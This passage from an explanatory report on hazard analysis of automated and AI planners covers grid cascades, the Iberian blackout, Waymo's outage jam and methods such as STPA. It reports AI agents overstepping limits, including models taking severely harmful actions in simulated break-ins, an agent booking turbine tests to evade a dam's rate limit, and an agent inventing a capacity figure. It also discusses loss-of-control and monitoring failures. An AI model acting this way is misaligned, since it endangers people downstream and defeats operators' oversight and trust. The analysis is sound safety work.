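A more capable planner can also help fill in what its objective omits. If it could read twenty years of release records, it might find that no operator ever exceeded 50 m³/s an hour and ask the owner why. The present planner would not do this, because its objective gives it no reason to look at the records.

A more capable agent has more unlisted routes available because it can use more tools and combine them in longer sequences. How often it takes one depends heavily on its training. In a simulated version of the break-ins, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The rate was 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models, and 21 percent for the older Opus 4.6. These figures may be too high for normal use, because the software running the test tried to provoke harmful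 actions. The models were also correct whenever they concluded that the test was a simulation.

Part of the difference may come from a choice Anthropic made in training Mythos 5. It had built exercises that set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It left these exercises out of the final version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. A dam owner could face the same choice between agents, because an agent that stops at every obstacle earns less in a trial than one that works around them.

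## Side effects of many automated systems acting together

Suppose nine other dams on the same grid install the same price-following planner as the hypothetical dam. When the power price rises from $20 to $100, all ten dams go from 50 to 500 MW at the same moment, and the grid has 4,500 MW more than it needs. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, the reserve for the whole interconnected European grid can counter an imbalance of up to 3,000 MW. A jump of 450 MW from one dam would be well within that, so an engineer who studied any of the ten dams alone would see no danger to the grid.

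### A new peak at midnight

A similar problem can arise with small devices. Suppose a town has 10,000 electric cars, and each needs two hours a night on a 7 kW charger. Without the cars, the town uses 50 MW in the evening and 30 MW after midnight. If the owners come home at a steady rate between 5 and 9 p.m. and plug in at once, about 5,000 cars are charging at any moment between 7 and 9 p.m., which adds 35 MW and raises peak demand to 85 MW.

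To move the charging out of the evening, the power company makes electricity cheaper from midnight to 7 a.m. Every charger then starts at midnight, and demand becomes

30 MW + 10,000 × 7 kW = 100 MW

The new peak is higher than the old one, and 70 MW of it arrives within seconds, even though each charger has found the cheapest plan for its owner. If the chargers spread their demand evenly over the seven cheap hours, they would add only 20 MW, and total demand would never exceed 50 MW. Nobody would pay more, but when a charger minimizes only its owner's bill, nothing in its objective favors a later start. If each charger instead picked a random start between midnight and 5 a.m., about 40 percent would be running at the busiest time, which would still reduce the peak to 58 MW.

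Power markets can synchronise whole power stations in this way, because companies trade electricity in fixed blocks of time. If demand climbs steadily by 6,000 MW an hour and power stations sell each hour's average as a flat block, generation is 3,000 MW too low just before each new hour and 3,000 MW too high just after it starts. The shortfall lowers the grid's frequency before the hour, and the surplus then raises it sharply. Quarter-hour blocks would reduce both errors to 750 MW. Real stations take some minutes to change their output, which makes the rise less sudden.

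The American research institute EPRI reports in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that schedule changes at the top of the hour have historically contributed to oscillations and reduced the margin for keeping the frequency steady. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects. Operators can at least prepare for these changes, because they know the timetable.

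Solar farms can also cut their output together when the electricity price falls below zero and their owners stop selling. European investigators have warned that such rapid cuts can abruptly change power flows in the grid, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

### The 50.2 Hz problem

European grids run at 50 hertz. German requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 made solar installations and other generators on the low-voltage network switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This rule makes sense for a single installation, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power and switching off removes some of it. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, points out that solar power was negligible at the time.

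By 2011 solar power was no longer negligible. An Ecofys study found that if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, about 9,000 MW of solar power could switch off at once, three times what the European reserve could cover. This would have turned a modest surplus of power into a large shortage. A later study found a similar threshold at 49.5 Hz, where wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27,000 MW would disconnect when the grid was already short of power.

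The people who wrote the rule apparently did not foresee how much solar power it would cover. Engineers were able to discover the danger before it caused a blackout because the threshold was in the rulebook and they knew roughly how much solar capacity there was.

Removing the danger took much longer. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by FNN, the German body that writes technical rules for power grids, estimated that about 315,000 installations needed new settings, at a cost of €65–175 million over three years. In most cases a technician had to visit the site. The government made the retrofit compulsory in July 2012. pv magazine (2014) reported that the work was delayed because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to work together.

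FNN proposed that about two-thirds of the capacity keep the simple switch-off, but with different frequency thresholds for different types of inverter. (An inverter converts a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current.) If 9,000 MW were divided equally among ten thresholds, crossing each one would switch off 900 MW, which the reserve could cover, and the frequency would probably stop rising before it reached the last threshold. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Clean Energy Wire reports that this has been mandatory across Europe since 2018 and has helped steady the grid.

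### Data centres that left the grid together

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. The line's protection cut the power and then, as usual, automatically tried to restore it in case the fault had cleared. It made three attempts from each end. Because the fault was permanent, the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, briefly lowering the voltage in the surrounding area each time.

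Many nearby data centres were set to switch to backup power if the voltage dipped three times within a minute, and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disappeared at once. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, puts the total loss of demand at about 1,500 MW and notes that grid operators had not anticipated it.

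The sudden surplus of power raised the frequency from 60 to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 7 percent above nominal. Neither rise was dangerous, though operators had to bring the voltage down. The line's protection had cleared every fault properly, and the data centres had kept their computers running, in effect by passing the disturbance on to the grid. Reviewers who examined the line and the data centres separately could therefore have concluded that everything worked.

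A single fault triggered a larger event on 22 July 2026. According to a preliminary account from PJM, the operator of that grid, 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected in Virginia. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, with 1,099 MW of load, to disconnect. PJM recorded a net drop in demand of about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind on its grid. The grid again avoided serious trouble, and PJM's operators corrected the imbalance within nine minutes.

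The problem was already known before the 2026 event. Another loss of about 1,500 MW had occurred in February 2025, and six days before the 2026 event the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such loads. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but it will not include minimum requirements for staying connected during a disturbance, which PJM expects in 2027. PJM had also seen a similar problem with wind and solar inverters, which once disconnected too readily during minor disturbances, and it had approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

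### Too many controllers correcting one error

Controllers can also disturb one another by repeatedly correcting the same error. Suppose the voltage on a line is too high by an amount e, and n identical controllers measure it at the same moment. Each lowers the voltage by a fraction k of the error. The new error is

e′ = (1 − nk)e

With k = 0.5, one controller halves the voltage error at every step, and two controllers remove it in one step. Five controllers multiply the error by −1.5, so a voltage that is 2 kV too high becomes 3 kV too low, then 4.5 kV too high. With n controllers, the error shrinks only if nk is less than 2. An engineer who tested one controller would rightly approve it, but adding a fifth could make the line unstable even though nobody had changed the design.

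Prices can link planners in the same way. If the planners for all ten dams schedule releases using yesterday's prices, they all choose the hours that were expensive yesterday and push down the price in those hours. The next day they all move their releases to other hours.

Real controllers differ in speed and location, so the formula is only a rough guide. Bialek (2026) argues in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that engineers understand individual inverters well but not how thousands of them behave in parallel. Inverters have many control loops in software, and grids with many inverters sometimes start to oscillate for no apparent reason.

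### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause.

Voltage in a grid depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded transmission lines absorb it, while lightly loaded ones can produce it and raise the voltage. Power stations can adjust how much they absorb, and operators can connect large coils called shunt reactors to absorb more.

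About half an hour before the blackout, the grid began to oscillate. The first oscillation lasted about five minutes, and investigators traced it to the controls of one renewable power plant. In the second, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe. The Spanish operator followed a protocol it shared with its French counterpart, reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some shunt reactors. The oscillations died away, but all three measures also raised the voltage.

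The voltage was still within its limits at 12:32, when generation started to fall for reasons investigators have only partly explained. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW one second after that. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants, because the lost plants had been absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less power without their output.

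The frequency then dropped, and automatic systems cut off customers to reduce demand. This is the normal remedy for a power shortage, but customers also absorb reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking this response would not have saved the grid. Both countries lost power less than 30 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

Automatic voltage control was largely missing or weak. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Only ten conventional power stations were adjusting to the voltage, fewer than usual, and some did less than the rules required. There was no financial penalty for falling short. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected.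 EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected the voltage. (Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for its review.)

Portugal set a lower maximum voltage than Spain, and its larger renewable plants helped to control the voltage. No Portuguese plant disconnected until the last few seconds, but the country still lost all power because the collapse of Spain's grid spread to Portugal's. The lines to France then disconnected automatically, which protected the rest of Europe.

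People had foreseen much of this. Bialek's paper calls the interaction between the oscillations and the voltage unexpected, but Bialek's slide presentation *Iberian blackout* (2026) says the rise in voltage itself "was NOT unexpected". Engineers know that lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, but they overlooked how a standard remedy for oscillations would affect a grid with so little voltage control.

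The missing control was also already known. EPRI (2025) noted that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, adds that the Spanish operator had identified the shortfall and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. The operator denies that it failed. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into the operator and several power companies, and these were still unresolved in August.

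### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the requests came in faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked already congested streets.

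A queue like this can go unnoticed until it suddenly grows. Suppose 20 employees can each answer one request a minute. In a small outage that produces 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 30 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and the last one will wait half an hour. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they worked in smaller outages. The company had planned for dark traffic lights, but apparently not for so many at once.

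Local News Matters reports that more than 1,500 cars were immobilised. The jam also tied up emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. In a filing with the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. City officials and Waymo later agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

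Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars don't have to request help at each dark traffic light (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent the same backlog of requests, but a mistaken message could make every car misjudge intersections at the same time.

### Fixed rules and capable planners

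None of these cases shows capable planners causing a cascade. Most of the automation followed fixed rules, such as a frequency threshold, a count of voltage dips or a constant ratio. Waymo's driving software is far more sophisticated, but the jam resulted from a cautious rule about asking for help and a shortage of people to answer.

The same arithmetic applies to any kind of automation. The midnight peak is 100 MW whether each charger follows a timer or searches thousands of plans. Better planners may synchronise more closely, because they all find the same cheapest hour.

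A planner that could predict the midnight rush might wait until 3 a.m. But if all 10,000 chargers ran copies of the same planner, they could all make the same prediction and start at 3. To avoid this, the planners would have to communicate or choose their start times at random, and their designers would have to give them an objective that rewards doing so.

The danger would also be harder to find in advance. German engineers could read the 50.2 Hz threshold in a rulebook and add up the capacity set to disconnect at that frequency. A learned planner has no such number to look up, and its response may change with the weather, the price of electricity or its latest update. Analysts would have to run many copies together in a simulated grid, under conditions their developers might never have tested.

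Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review the security risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure. They argue that shared models, common software and synchronised automation can spread a failure along paths that don't appear on a map of physical connections. For instance, two water utilities with no pipe between them could make the same mistake on the same day because they use the same supplier's model. The review organises existing literature and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how likely such a cascade is.

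### Who can analyse the whole system

A HAZOP team's drawings usually cover only the plant itself. STPA suits the problem better because its diagrams can include several controllers acting on one process, but a plant's owner would normally include only its own controllers. Impact assessors consider cumulative effects, though mainly those of known projects in the same area. The owner of one dam also has no access to the other nine planners' settings and no authority to change them.

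Grid operators are better placed because they already check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line or power station. They could treat all devices with the same setting as one component, as an analyst does with a shared input card in a fault tree. The German solar installations set to switch off at 50.2 Hz would then have counted as a single 9,000 MW power station.

*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a method for predicting cascades by checking whether a first disconnection will push the voltage past other plants' protection settings. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the protection devices' reaction time. However, the analysts knew the simulated plants' settings. In Spain, many real settings differed from the requirements, and the expert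 panel could not establish why most of the 928 MW disconnected.

A correct analysis is useful only to someone with the power to act on it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) classifies groups of AI agents by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several may share a set of rules, or there may be no common authority. The framework is about language-model agents, but it also fits the older cases. Waymo controlled all its cars and began updating them within days, whereas Germany had to coordinate hundreds of thousands of owners. In the United States, data centres are still outside NERC's reliability standards.

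The grid operator's rules would probably cover the ten dams. The operator could have them start their daily rise in output one minute apart, so that the grid never had to absorb more than 450 MW at once. The last dam would wait nine minutes and lose about $5,400 a day, or 1.3 percent of its revenue, and the dams could take turns going last. The rivers below them would still rise as fast as before, because the grid operator isn't responsible for the safety of anglers.

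## Hazard analysis and impact assessment of learned planners

So far, anyone analysing the hypothetical dam could read the planner's objective and limits. Suppose the owner now replaces that planner with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Every hour, the network takes in six readings, such as the power price and the reservoir level, and sets the next release. It consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they contain a rule about the river.

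### What the analysts can no longer read

A HAZOP team compares the plant with its design intent. The engineers can tell the team what they rewarded during training, but the network may have learned some other behaviour that earned the same reward. An STPA team has to judge each command in each context. If each of the six readings has ten levels, there are 10⁶ contexts, and the four types of unsafe control action give four million questions about the release alone, compared with 192 in the earlier count for the dam.

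The answers can also become outdated. A biologist might spend the spring measuring how the network's releases affect the fish, then have to start again because the engineers retrained the network in June.

The owner can miss a large cumulative change by comparing each version of the planner only with the one before. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that AI developers increasingly judge a new model's risk relative to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's, and warn that the total risk can then rise undetected. Suppose the dam's owner accepts any update whose fastest hourly change is at most 10 percent above the previous version's. Starting from 50 m³/s, ten updates could raise it to 50 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 130 m³/s, and each would pass. If the owner had compared every version with the old operators'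 limit, the first increase would have failed.

### Testing the planner one phase at a time

Analysts who can't read a controller can still test it. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt STPA to reinforcement learning in this way:

1. The analysts name the losses, hazards and safety constraints, as in ordinary STPA.
2. They divide the task into subtasks. They can split it by phases in time, group situations in which the network's internal activity is similar, or ask experts.
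3. Engineers train the network on the whole task, and the analysts then test it on each subtask separately.
4. The analysts sort its mistakes into the four types of unsafe control action.
5. They repeat the tests with disturbances, such as sensor noise, slow actuators or wind, to find the conditions that lead to each mistake.
6. They turn the results into operating limits and changes to the training. The engineers retrain the network, and the analysts return to the second step.

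The case study is a simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and fly no faster than 15 metres per second. After 20 million steps of training, the researchers divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They published results for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone has to get past a tree to a target on the other side:

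| Test | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| No wind | 100% |
| Wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| Wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| Wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| Wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees close together, no wind | 90% |

In the calm runs with one tree, the drone reached the target every time but came within 0.25 metres of the tree. Counting only successful flights would have given it a perfect score. The researchers traced most failures in the harder tests to steering that was too weak, although in wind it was sometimes too strong.

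They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with their analysis, because flying too close to an obstacle is the first hazard on their list and the drone did so in still air. The sample was also small. A drone that crashed in 14 percent of flights would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

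The researchers then added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for a later paper. Their work therefore does not yet show whether the last step, which the method depends on for its promised improvement, makes the drone safer.

At the dam, the subtasks might be the morning rise, the hours at full flow, the fall and the low flow at night. An analyst who recorded the hourly change in release would see a jump of 450 m³/s in the first test of the rise, while one who recorded revenue would see a perfect score. The analysis is still most likely to go wrong at the first step, because the dam's rate limit was only a habit, whereas the drone's distance limit was in its written requirements. The results also depend on which disturbances the analyst chooses. Senczyszyn and colleagues varied the wind and the trees because they expected these to matter, and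 they acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases and anything the simulator leaves out.

### Tracing a hazard back to training

Tests can show what a network does wrong without showing why. Analysts can use two methods developed at the University of Liverpool to look for the causes in how people built the network.

The first, HILLS, is an extension of HAZOP. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) run a separate HAZOP at each of three levels: the whole machine, the process of developing the learned component, and the layers inside the network. They also add guide words, including "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (for data altered by an attacker).

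They applied HILLS to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the top level, they used the deviation "no action" to identify a hazard in which the camera stops sending data and the current pushes the vehicle off course. They suggested an acoustic guidance system as a backup. At the second level, they used "wrong label" to identify a hazard in which people mislabel the training images and the vehicle later fails to recognise objects. A HAZOP team working from a drawing of the finished vehicle would have had no node for the people who label the images.

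The second method is DeepSTPA, from *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The paper surveys 31 studies that had applied STPA to systems with learned components and lists only two as modelling development as well as operation. DeepSTPA adds the developers and their decisions to the control diagram. In a case study of a car's automatic emergency brake, one unsafe control action is "incomplete reward function design", in which a developer forgets a secondary goal and the trained network then brakes wrongly.

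The dam planner has the same flaw. Analysts don't strictly need a new method to find it, because the planner's ordinary STPA diagram already had the owner at the top, setting the objective. But a learned planner involves many more such decisions. People also built the simulator, chose which years of prices to train on, and decided when the training was finished. A diagram that includes the simulator's builders gives analysts a reason to ask whether the builders fitted the simulated river to any fast changes in flow.

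There is little evidence that either method finds more real hazards. The DeepSTPA researchers compared their analysis with another team's ordinary STPA of a braking system, rated their own "comprehensive" and the other "partial", and acknowledged that theirs took more time. They didn't check either analysis against actual failures. Some resulting requirements are also too general to enforce. An inspector can measure whether a release changes by more than 50 m³/s in an hour, but could hardly check an instruction to balance exploration and exploitation during training.

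### A standard for harm without failure

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) is a car industry standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing is broken. These hazards come from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification leaves something out or the system performs too poorly for the situation. For example, a working camera might fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun.

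ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks and leaves faults to ISO 26262. It covers foreseeable misuse, according to ISO, and remote assistance that can lead to a safety hazard, which might include confirmations like those that overwhelmed Waymo's staff in San Francisco. The standard doesn't apply to dams, but the missing rate limit is a clear example of an insufficiency of specification.

Engineers first identify hazards and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They then test the vehicle in the hazardous scenarios they know about. The ISO standard also covers "residual risk due to unknown hazardous scenarios", meaning dangerous situations that nobody has listed. Engineers must find as many of these as they can, so that they can fix or avoid them, and show that the risk from the rest is acceptably low. After release, they monitor vehicles on the road and check, among other things, whether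 their earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025).

Engineers can measure the risk from situations that nobody has thought of by running the system and counting the dangerous surprises. If these occur at random, r times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. After T years without a dangerous surprise, engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/T.

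A year without dangerous surprises at the dam would still be compatible with an average of almost three a year. To show that they happen less than once in ten years, the owner would need 30 years without one. A fleet of 10,000 cars gathers 30 years of experience in little more than a day, but there is only one dam on this river. The count also starts again whenever the engineers retrain the planner, unless they can show that its behaviour hasn't changed in any important way.

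Simulation is faster. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes research that uses genetic algorithms to look for rare, dangerous traffic situations. The program creates many scenarios, keeps the most dangerous, combines and alters them, and repeats. In one study, the researchers tested this only at road junctions.

At the dam, a similar search could vary the power price, the inflow and the equipment faults. The program would find the jump of 450 m³/s almost immediately if it scored each scenario by how fast the release changed, but it might never flag the jump if it scored them by how close the reservoir came to overflowing. This kind of search is good at finding unknown combinations of conditions that lead to a known type of harm, but people still have to specify the harm.

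### The people and safeguards around the model

A planner is only one part of the system that keeps a river safe. Several recent studies of loss of control over AI therefore examine the organisation around a model. One of the earliest, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

Definitions of loss of control vary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the code of practice for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, which describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that definition, the dam's owner has not lost control, because the owner can switch the planner off at any time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci,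 Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit, requiring that people be able to restrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. An owner who reviews the schedules only once a week would not meet that requirement.

Barrett and colleagues wrote a table of prompts for analysts that lists ways a person could lose control of an AI system. For example, the AI may act faster than the person can follow, or nobody may have set the safety constraint because regulators have not caught up with the technology. They assume that a person is the controller and the AI is part of what the person controls, so their table would help analyse the owner's supervision of the planner. But the planner at the dam is itself an automated controller, and they left such AI systems for later work. They also did not compare their method with others.

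Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They considered HAZOP but did not use it because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent.

The first method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a search for gaps in documents that describe how an organisation plans to control something. Using material published by real AI companies, the researchers found about 50 gaps. For example, someone had the authority to expand the agent's deployment, but the documents named nobody with the authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person and not have said so publicly.

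With STPA, they found ways in which a correct order to stop the agent could come too late, such as a slow approval procedure or a warning stuck in a queue. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) then helped them look for harm that builds up in ordinary work. Analysts using FRAM describe each activity, what it depends on and how much it normally varies, and ask what happens when several vary in the same direction. The researchers found four patterns:

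- The company replaces the model overnight, while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
- Pressure to work faster loosens several safeguards at the same time.
- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation first and end up confirming it instead of examining the code independently.

An engineer who tested only the model would find none of these problems, because they arise from how people use and supervise it.

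All but the third are easy to apply to the dam. For example, if an alarm flags any schedule that differs unusually from last year's, then after an update it would be comparing the new planner's schedules with the old one's. If the planner resets the release every five minutes and an operator needs half an hour to review an alarm, the planner would make six more changes before the operator could stop it.

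Loosening safeguards can add more risk than it seems to. If the dam has four independent safeguards and each misses one dangerous schedule in ten, one in 10,000 (0.1⁴) gets past all four. If each misses two in ten instead, 16 in 10,000 (0.2⁴) get past all four, so doubling each safeguard's miss rate lets through 16 times as many dangerous schedules.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data and say they haven't confirmed any of them in practice. They relied on published descriptions, whereas analysts using FRAM normally watch people at work. The method also assumes that nobody, including the AI, is trying to get around the controls.

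Ziosi and colleagues describe a related gap in AI companies' safety frameworks, which concentrate on what a model can do and give less systematic attention to what people connect it to. The language-model agent that booked turbine tests to avoid the dam's rate limit created a hazard because it was connected to the maintenance calendar. Without the calendar, the same model would have had to keep to the limit or find another way around it.

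### Language models that draft the analysis

A full STPA takes experts a long time, which is one reason software developers seldom do one. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft much of the analysis for an app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them identify 20 groups with a stake in the app, 145 losses those groups might suffer, and 1,159 hazards that could cause the losses. It took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then merged the hazards into 50, with people supervising.

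One of the 50 hazards was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. This is a physical side effect, and it has little to do with the accuracy of the app's answers. The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without such a systematic search.

The length of the list is weak evidence of its quality. The list includes the system's lack of user customisation, which few safety engineers would count as a hazard. Hong and colleagues studied a single example and had no independent list of real hazards, so they couldn't measure how many the model missed. They got 10 to 15 suggested remedies per hazard, or at least 500 for 50 hazards, but pursued remedies for only three of the hazards.

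A language model would probably help the dam's analysts most in the first step, listing the losses. A model that names 20 affected groups for a hiking app would very likely name anglers and fish for a river. Merging the hazards is riskier. Reducing 1,159 hazards to 50 puts about 23 in each group on average, and "water levels vary" could replace "the river rises faster than a person can wade ashore", so someone should read the full list before it is shortened.

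### Agents that look for dangerous outages

The grid agent that Tsybina and colleagues tested simulated only faults that its prompt named. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) sets agents the harder task of finding the dangerous faults themselves. The test grid has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous failures. An agent may simulate up to 80 of these pairs and then has to report the 20 it ranks as worst. The researchers simulated all 1,035 to get the right answers, and repeated the test for eight patterns of supply and demand.

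They compared four language models with simple programs that choose outages by a fixed rule:

| Method | Share of the 20 worst outages tested and reported | Severity of the worst outage tested, relative to the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Program that picks the most heavily loaded lines | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 96% |
| Program that mixes three rules | 22.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% | 90% |
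| Random choice | 7.9% | 93% |
| Command-R | 1.9% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.3% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than chance but worse than a rule that an engineer could explain in one sentence, and its results varied widely between the eight patterns. Qwen3.5 used its full budget and did about as well as random choice, because it relied on a ranking tool that happened to work badly on this grid. Command-R found 13 percent of the worst outages but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases, so most of what it found would never have reached an operator.

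Stronger models may soon beat the simple rule, and an agent could use that rule as a tool. On a grid this small, an engineer could also simulate every pair of lines. Searching well matters more on a real grid, since one with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs.

Mylonas and colleagues are especially concerned about agents that wrongly treat a dangerous situation as safe. They define a false-safe rate as the share of dangerous outages that an agent leaves out of its report or reports without simulating them. They count the worst 5 percent of outages as dangerous, or 52 for each pattern. They give no results for this rate, but their other figures set limits on it. An agent can report only 20 outages, so even a perfect one would miss 32 of the 52, or 62 percent. On average, GPT-5.5 correctly reported six of the 20 worst, so its rate must be between 62 and 88 percent.

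These numbers look alarming mainly because of the test's design. Leaving an outage off a list of the 20 worst does not mean declaring it safe. A busy operator might still assume it is safe, much as the students and mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree hardly noticed what was missing.

The benchmark also measures only overloaded lines and areas cut off from the grid, not voltage, so an agent with a perfect score could miss the kind of event that blacked out Spain and Portugal. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger they found, although they had a tool for changing the output of power stations. A program that used the tool reduced the average severity of the 20 worst outages by 7.7 percent.

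### Agents that assess new connections

Before a factory or solar farm connects to a grid, engineers study whether the grid can handle it, a process similar to a small impact assessment. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that reads a request in ordinary language and runs the simulations. In 50 test requests using the model DeepSeek-V3, the agent chose the right tool 84 percent of the time. In most of its errors, it asked for more information when the request was already complete, which wastes time but endangers nobody. In a trial of eight complete requests using GPT-4o, the agent asked so many questions that it never ran a study.

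One error during development was much more serious. Someone asked how much load a certain point on the grid could take, and the agent, then using DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 MW without running a simulation. That was about 33 times the true limit of 3.9 MW. A planner that relied on the answer could have overloaded the grid while staying within the limit it had been given.

Shamseldein added three defences. The instructions forbid invented figures, the software sends capacity questions directly to the simulator, and a scanner adds a warning to answers that contain numbers when no simulation has run. In a later test of eight capacity questions, neither DeepSeek model invented a number, even with the second and third defences switched off. That is reassuring about the models, but it means the test couldn't show whether those two defences work.

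Even with correct figures, the agent could miss cumulative effects. If it checked each request against today's grid, it would approve two separate 3 MW requests at that point, although their 6 MW total exceeds the 3.9 MW limit.

### What developers disclose and assessors examine

According to Carlucci and colleagues, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks. Readers can check whether a framework describes the developer's controls but not whether those controls still work, because current rules generally don't require figures such as the time between an alarm and an intervention. The dam's owner could truthfully write that an operator may overrule any schedule, even if no operator had managed to do so in time. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summary figures and giving auditors the full data in confidence,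 since monitoring details could help an attacker.

Some organisations also carry out impact assessments of algorithms. Hong and colleagues criticise existing approaches for being applied ad hoc and for focusing on the model, mostly on bias and fairness. Assessors who work this way tend to overlook the safeguards, monitoring and human oversight around the model. For example, they might check how accurately the dam's planner predicts revenue without examining how its plans affect the river.

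An environmental assessor would start with the river. The public could usually comment on a draft of a full impact statement, but if the owner assessed the planner privately, a fishing club would have no chance to point out that people stand in the water.

Retraining is a problem for either kind of assessor. They can avoid it by assessing the limits on the flow instead of a particular schedule, as the Bureau of Reclamation did at Glen Canyon. Such an assessment could remain valid through any number of updates to the dam's planner if separate equipment enforced the limits and the assessors had assumed that the planner would reach them every day.

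## Planners that measure their own side effects

All the methods so far rely on people to find a planner's side effects. Some AI researchers have instead tried to make the planner itself avoid them, by adding to its objective a penalty for changing the world. If this worked, the owner of the hypothetical dam would not need to know about the operators' unwritten limit, because the penalty would discourage the planner from disturbing the river.

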